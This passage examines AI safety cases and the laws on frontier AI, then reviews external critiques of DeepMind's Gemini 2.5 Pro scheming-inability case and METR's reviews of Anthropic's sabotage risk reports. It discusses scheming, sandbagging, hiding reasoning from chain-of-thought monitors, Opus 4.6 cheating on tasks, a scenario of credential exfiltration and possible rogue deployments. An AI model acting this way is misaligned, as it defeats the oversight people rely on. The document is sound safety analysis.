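UK defence guidance calls material like B and C counter-evidence, which the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56 defines as evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument. The guidance advises teams to keep challenging the safety case throughout the system's life, and to search for counter-evidence, record it, analyse it and act on it. Searching is important because authors who wait for counter-evidence will find less of it than those who look for it, and may sincerely report that they know of none.

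All of these rules require someone to deal with any disagreement that bears on the conclusion, and to record how they did so in a way another person can follow. None requires every document in the file to agree. It is harder to say how well the rules work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the evidence for the value of safety cases in general to be poor, consisting mostly of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of big projects. I don't know of any study that measures how many accidents a counter-evidence rule has prevented.

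### What the law requires of AI developers

The new laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, deal more with false statements and disclosure than with whether a developer's claims are consistent with each other.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing such risks and may not misstate how far they comply with it. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

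Suppose a large developer published A but not B or C. A prosecutor could call the statement misleading, because readers would take the test scores more seriously than the developer's own staff did. The developer would answer that its staff accepted A in good faith, but the exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable. A court would have to ask whether the staff were entitled to tolerate the conflict, and it wouldn't simply adopt their criteria. The case would be harder if the developer published all three claims, because readers could see the conflict and it would be less obvious that anyone had misled them.

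SB 53 also requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far it involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so the developer may truthfully report that it involved none. Developers may also redact parts of what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An outsider may therefore see A but not B, because B was redacted.

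New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, also forbids materially false or misleading statements. It is of little use to reviewers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models provides for more outside scrutiny. Developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. In the report, they must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is fairly close to a safety case that lists its defeaters. Signatories also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model unless, for example, it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they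 can't find a qualified evaluator.

Testing a model is different from auditing an argument, though. An outside evaluator might produce excellent evidence for B, hand it over, and never see what the developer does with A. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code spells out anything like the auditor's duty to resolve inconsistent evidence before giving an opinion. A regulator could probably reach the same result indirectly, by arguing that a justification resting on conflicting claims is no justification or that a statement was misleading, but I would rather have the duty written down.

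### What defenders of the distinction can say

Reviewers are also a community with their own criteria, so their acceptance is relative, just as the authors' is. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ's standards for accepting BAE's work were at least as lax as BAE's standards for producing it. The House committee similarly accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee.

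Even if every acceptance is relative to some community, outside review depends on the reviewers' acceptance, and their written rules treat a relevant conflict as unfinished work. Reviewers also differ from authors in what they stand to lose. An auditor who approves inconsistent accounts can lose a licence, whereas whoever prepared the accounts may get a bonus. This independence is always a matter of degree, which is a reason to strengthen it rather than accept the authors' word.

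A better reply is that people can agree on written criteria in advance. A regulator and a manufacturer might agree to allow two figures for the same quantity, provided that the text is clear about where each applies and the safety analysis uses the more dangerous one. Under that rule, 0.6 and 2.5 degrees could both have appeared in the same set of documents, and the analysis would have had to use 2.5. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it is no longer a case for accepting a contradiction, because once it is clear where each figure applies, both statements can be true and a reviewer can check them.

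An agreed rule might still permit a real contradiction, such as A beside B and C with no restriction on any of them. The regulator's consent would then resolve the complaint about unwritten criteria but not the one about checking, because no result of the new test would count against the developer. A regulator who acts for the public shouldn't agree to such a rule.

Openness to outsiders can't require consistency, because physicists tolerate the inconsistency between quantum mechanics and relativity even though anyone may read the papers, repeat the experiments and publish objections.

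This reply refutes the strongest form of the argument, that nothing inconsistent can survive outside checking. But outsiders can check physics well because physicists say in advance which theory they will use for which prediction. If a prediction from relativity fails, they can't explain the failure away by switching to quantum mechanics, and thousands of other physicists stand to gain from catching anyone who tries. A safety case has few readers, and they may depend on the developer for access to the model, the test data and sometimes their fees. A developer could compare its safety case to physics much more credibly if it named the claims behind each conclusion and opened its tests to rivals. Some tests are dangerous to publish, though, so developers can't always open them even if they want to.

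The reply that worries me most is about incentives. If reviewers reject any safety case that contains a conflict, the easiest way to pass is to delete claim B. Authors can do this without lying, by deciding that the evidence for B is preliminary or belongs in another document, or they can stop looking for more of it. Critics of safety cases already worry about confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and noticing what supports a view one holds, and requiring a case to be free of conflicts would reward that habit.

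A company can easily keep an awkward test result to itself, as Boeing did. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in an internal document, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and repeated it in six updates between 2015 and 2018. Although nobody had threatened to reject the aircraft over an inconsistency, Boeing never gave the result to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

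Reviewers should therefore first require authors to disclose whatever counts against the conclusion, and make it safer to disclose a conflict than to hide one. A reviewer who finds B in the safety case should ask for work on it, but should treat it as far more serious if they later discover that the developer left B out. Then, when the authors ask someone else to rely on the conclusion, reviewers should require the claims used to support it to be consistent. A developer could then submit a file full of disagreements, provided they also identify which claims support T and explain why none of the disagreements affects those claims.

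## What outside reviews of AI developers' safety claims have found

Outsiders have published only a few detailed reviews of AI developers' arguments that their models are safe. The most detailed cover a safety case from Google DeepMind and several risk reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The reviewers mostly found gaps in the developers' arguments, where every claim could be true and the conclusion still false. None reported a strict contradiction within an argument. The reviewers also disagreed with the developers about how much some of the evidence showed, but that doesn't make either side's argument inconsistent.

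### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme

A model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of the company's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in this way. About a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They describe an argument with two branches:

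1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

If both statements are true, the model can't cause severe harm. The second is true if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, so DeepMind needed to show only that one was missing, though it tested for both.

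Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone to avoid being influenced by the others. Two of them later checked the logic, taking one branch each and then criticising each other's work. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural wish to show that it was. The reviewers raised many of their concerns in the first reading and developed them in later work.

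Bloomfield is one of the creators of Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, and some of the faults the team listed are departures from the rules of CAE. For example, DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims without an argument for why the evidence supported them. A developer that prefers another method might dismiss some of these complaints, but the objections to the first branch don't depend on any particular method.

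### Whether severe harm needs great stealth

DeepMind justifies requiring so much stealth by comparing models with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as skilled as those people to do the same. In DeepMind's diagram this becomes "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", with "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph that they call an intuitive analogy. The analogy depends on the assumptions that oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that models will get at least as much oversight as employees do, and that models resemble humans in the ways that matter to an overseer.

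The reviewers offer two main counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed, so the damage didn't require stealth.

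CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind's diagram words it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss wasn't severe by the reviewers' standard. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

DeepMind could also reply that accidents don't show what a saboteur can get away with. But a saboteur could have submitted the same faulty update and passed it off as a mistake. That would take some stealth, though probably less than the most skilled humans have.

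The reviewers also invented scenarios that depend largely on an employee's mistake. In one, a safety researcher tests a model in an environment that should be sealed, but gives it a privileged account and an open internet connection. The model finds valuable credentials, sends them outside the company and sets up a foothold there. The reviewers think stealth and situational awareness would help the model do this but wouldn't be necessary.

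The reviewers recommend changing the "or" in the second branch to "and", so that DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both abilities. They argue that either one may be enough for severe harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find the information it needs in its instructions, and one with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The change would cover both cases, but not the researcher's mistake, which requires neither ability. To cover that, DeepMind would have to follow the reviewers' other suggestion and either narrow its top claim or add another line of argument.

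### Looking for a contradiction in DeepMind's case

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract describes the model only as "almost certainly incapable", and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming. These statements differ in strength and scope, but they can all be true, because a model that could not cause severe harm at all could not cause it by scheming. However, DeepMind's evidence is about scheming, so most of the broader claim has no support. Narrower wording would close this gap.

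DeepMind's argument assumes that people will oversee models at least as closely as they oversee employees, but DeepMind also warns that developers may cut back on oversight. The warning is a reason to doubt the assumption but doesn't contradict it, because developers may be tempted to cut back and still not do it.

The most awkward result comes from one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. Although the models went undetected, the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth, and a model can be persuasive without being as stealthy as the most skilled humans.

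The reviewers contradicted themselves once. Their main text says DeepMind's argument requires only *basic* situational awareness, but an appendix says it requires both abilities at "top-human level". The slip matters little, but it is closer to a strict contradiction than anything they report about DeepMind.

### What DeepMind's tests support

Two of the reviewers also rated the evidence. They asked of each claim how much more one would expect the test results if it were true than if it were false, which is the same comparison as in Good's formula. They gave verbal ratings instead of numbers, because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective:

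| Claim | Support for the stealth version | Support for the situational-awareness version |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a fair test of the ability | moderate | weak |
| The model does badly on the tasks | moderate | moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | weak | weak |

The ratings fall in the last row because a model might fail the tasks for other reasons, or might do better in a real deployment with more tools, memory and context. Only two of the five stealth tasks provide much support. In one, the model must cover its tracks, and in the other it must get prohibited content past a screening program. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tasks depend on the same step, in which the model must notice that it can't finish unless it changes a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count the eleven tasks as about three distinct tests. Rating the evidence helped the reviewers mainly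 by making them look at it from several angles. They didn't find the ratings themselves directly useful.

The review also contains three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case. Barrett and colleagues use them to argue that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will happen.

The first counter-case is that test results may be unreliable because a model may *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but offered no argument to rule it out. The problem is worst for the tests of situational awareness, because a model with enough of it might recognise the tests and fail them deliberately. DeepMind therefore relies on something like claim A in the invented example, that the tests brought out the model's full ability. Claim B would be that Gemini 2.5 Pro had recognised these tests, but nobody claimed this, so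 DeepMind's set contains an unanswered doubt about A but no conflict.

The reviewers add that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can do this by observing behaviour alone. If they are right, better behavioural tests wouldn't fix DeepMind's argument or any other safety case that relies almost entirely on such tests.

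The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind never specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. Models can work faster than people and produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. People checking the work also get tired and come to trust a system that is usually right. The outside reviewers add that oversight is no longer independent of the model if the model helps to write the monitoring software.

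The third counter-case is that testing a product isn't enough. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next update, a fault in the testing software could distort them, and a company under commercial pressure might weaken its controls after the tests. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence about the organisation as well as the product. DeepMind provided almost no evidence about its organisation, though a research paper may not be the usual place for it.

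### The doubts DeepMind left open

DeepMind had already raised ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list. For example, it had noted that a model might have superhuman coding skills that let it do harm without much stealth, that the tests might be too specific, and that the human scores it used for comparison were few and noisy.

According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind considers the defeaters (doubts about its own safety case) important but expects the case to hold for the near future. Both can be true because an important doubt may turn out to be mistaken, or may concern a risk that is small for now. But DeepMind did not estimate the risks from these doubts or explain why those risks were tolerable, which it would have to do to accept them as residual. The reviewers could only assume that it found the risks acceptable.

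DeepMind drew its conclusion only "for the near future", which it limited to the model's immediate successors over four months. That limit reasonably addresses doubts about later changes, such as a developer giving the model better tools or cutting its spending on oversight. But it doesn't address doubts about tests that DeepMind had already run. If the model sandbagged, or if the human scores were too noisy to compare with, the conclusion lacked support when DeepMind published it.

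How much this matters depends on what the safety case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a summary that DeepMind published with the model, cites the safety case, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or intended it as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. A research paper may reasonably leave doubts open, and DeepMind was candid in listing them. But if managers relied on the argument, they also needed to record why they were proceeding despite the doubts.

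### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic gave its reviewers far more material. In October 2025, it published a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) on whether its models might take misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply an argument that the risk had fallen to a level set in advance, an argument the report didn't make. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

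METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic written questions and spoke to some of its staff. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three main claims behind that conclusion.

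One of those claims was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on *complex* tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad motive, might be simple. The claim could therefore be true while the model still hid a motive, which leaves a gap in the argument. On another point, Anthropic and METR disagreed directly about whether a misaligned model would benefit from pretending to be less capable. Anthropic thought it rarely would, because people would then trust it with less. METR thought such a model might gain by waiting for a better opportunity.

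The most useful finding came from a questionnaire in which METR asked whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. People often monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises those signs, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

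Anthropic stated its first answer with more confidence than the evidence justified, and found this out only because an outsider asked a second time. The later evidence didn't quite contradict that answer, because it showed only that the pressure might not be negligible.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been removed. Anthropic also addressed some of METR's points in conversation or in writing.

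Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team wrote the internal review and had the same information as the people who wrote the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, the team checked facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. Such a team can see more than outsiders usually can, but its members work for the company whose argument they are judging.

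Anthropic published the report before everyone agreed. It didn't accept every concern in the two reviews, and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but it preferred to release the work as it stood. This didn't mean accepting a conflicting set of claims, because Anthropic published its critics' claims under their names without adopting them as its own. Readers could therefore see who believed what and hold each party to its own statements.

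The pilot also had low stakes. Anthropic (2025) explained in the report that Opus 4 hadn't reached the capability level at which company policy would require such an argument. Publishing unresolved disagreements about an exercise is good practice, but deploying a dangerous system while its reviewers still disputed a claim that the decision relied on would be harder to justify.

### A claim METR couldn't confirm

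Anthropic's next sabotage report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the version of 11 February, and a separate review examined the revised version of 3 March. METR agreed both times that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its views on the four main claims were more mixed:

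| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model trained in Anthropic's usual way is relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | mostly agrees | agrees |
| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | agrees | agrees |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | uncertain | uncertain |
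| 4. The model's limited planning and hidden reasoning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | agrees | agrees |

Claims 2 and 3 correspond closely to D and A in the invented example. D is the test result, and A is the reason to think the tests didn't miss anything. METR accepts that the assessment found no dangerous goals but isn't sure it would have detected them. METR expects that models can recognise the test scenarios as artificial, which is close to B. It doesn't assert C, that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, but asks Anthropic to investigate this. The claims therefore don't contradict each other, but claim 2 is much less reassuring while claim 3 is in doubt.

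METR also said the claim that training gives the model no significant incentive towards dangerous goals was "somewhat in tension" with the model's behaviour. When METR measured how long a task each model could manage, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in 5. It warned that this comparison is rough because it had used different software and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs.

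The claims are in tension but don't contradict each other, because a model can cheat on programming tasks without having a coherent plan to do harm. They would contradict each other only if a model that cheats must have dangerous, coherent goals. METR doesn't assume this. It treats the cheating as weak evidence of some misaligned goals, and as a sign that the assessment may have missed other bad behaviour.

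METR complained that Anthropic never said what kind or frequency of bad behaviour would count against its claim about dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, Anthropic can call any new example regrettable but compatible with its claim, and nobody can show that this is wrong.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for March no longer lists two significant and six minor issues from the earlier review. In February, for example, METR objected that the argument for claim 1 dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, although misaligned goals might come from other stages. METR dropped that objection after Anthropic's revision and rated the reasoning for claim 1 as sufficient. But the March review still lists significant issues with the reasoning for claims 3 and 4.

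METR and Anthropic therefore reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is relevant, but a few weeks is too short a period to show much about the risk of rare catastrophes. It also couldn't have been used to approve the model's release, because it didn't exist yet.

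### A survey of sixteen employees

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's reporting, the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the claim but finds the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because months of public use had brought no credible reports of the model automating an important field.

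Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. Even if all 16 had answered "unlikely", the risk could still have been large. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 per cent.

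The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", and its title referred to the safety threshold that Anthropic hoped to rule out. Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

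The survey also did not fully support the conclusion. Even if the model can't replace researchers completely, it might do all the programming and run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and progress could then speed up enough to be dangerous. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that it was one.

Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It then told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. In fact, fifteen participants had put the chance below 50 per cent and one hadn't answered. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR still judged the evidence inadequate.

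This miscount is probably the nearest thing to a contradiction in any of the reviews. If Anthropic's sentence meant "all 16 answered no", Anthropic's own records show that it was false. If it was about what the employees believed, it might still be true, since the sixteenth may also have thought that the model didn't meet the threshold, but Anthropic had no answer from that employee to support it. The conflict is between a claim and its evidence, not between two claims.

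METR had repeated the mistake in its March reviews. Relying on Anthropic's published description, it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when it obtained more details for the later review. An independent reviewer can easily pass on a developer's error if it has nothing to check the developer's summary against.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a stronger accusation about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. He complained that at several points Anthropic concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. The report would contradict itself if a concession implied that a conclusion was false, but if the concession only made the conclusion less likely, Anthropic would be overconfident rather than inconsistent. Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,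 which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### What reviewers could see and publish

Barrett's team relied almost entirely on DeepMind's public documents, but DeepMind had no control over what the team published. METR saw much more, under agreements that gave the developer some control. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either of METR's 2026 reviews of its reports, but it didn't. It also let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so a missing review would at least have attracted attention. After Anthropic's checks, METR made only one change, rewording a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

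The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. Anthropic let its stress-testing team, other technical staff and some outside reviewers see the redacted text. METR judged that publishing this text would have some downside for Anthropic and would add little to what the public knew about the risk. It thought Anthropic could have revealed a little more of one passage, and should also have mentioned operational security in the label on the single redaction made for public safety.

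Anthropic's private answers to METR may matter more than the redactions. METR dropped several objections because of them, and the public can't judge whether they were good enough. Some of the answers also raised new concerns. Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

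METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. For its 2025 review, it wanted to check for misstatements by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's replies to its questionnaire, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account matched the company's in substance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between models. These arrangements work if the developer is honest and makes occasional mistakes, but they would protect much less against one that set out to deceive its reviewers.

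The two clearest corrections, about training pressure and the survey, came from questions about unpublished material. Barrett's team had no comparable way to test DeepMind's statements, so their report of no strict contradiction is some evidence about the published argument, but very little about whether it matched DeepMind's internal records.

METR had more editorial freedom in an early 2026 joint assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies had no right to approve the public report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and to unpublished information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human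 knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

The companies could withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their unpublished information, and they could redact or anonymise it. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.
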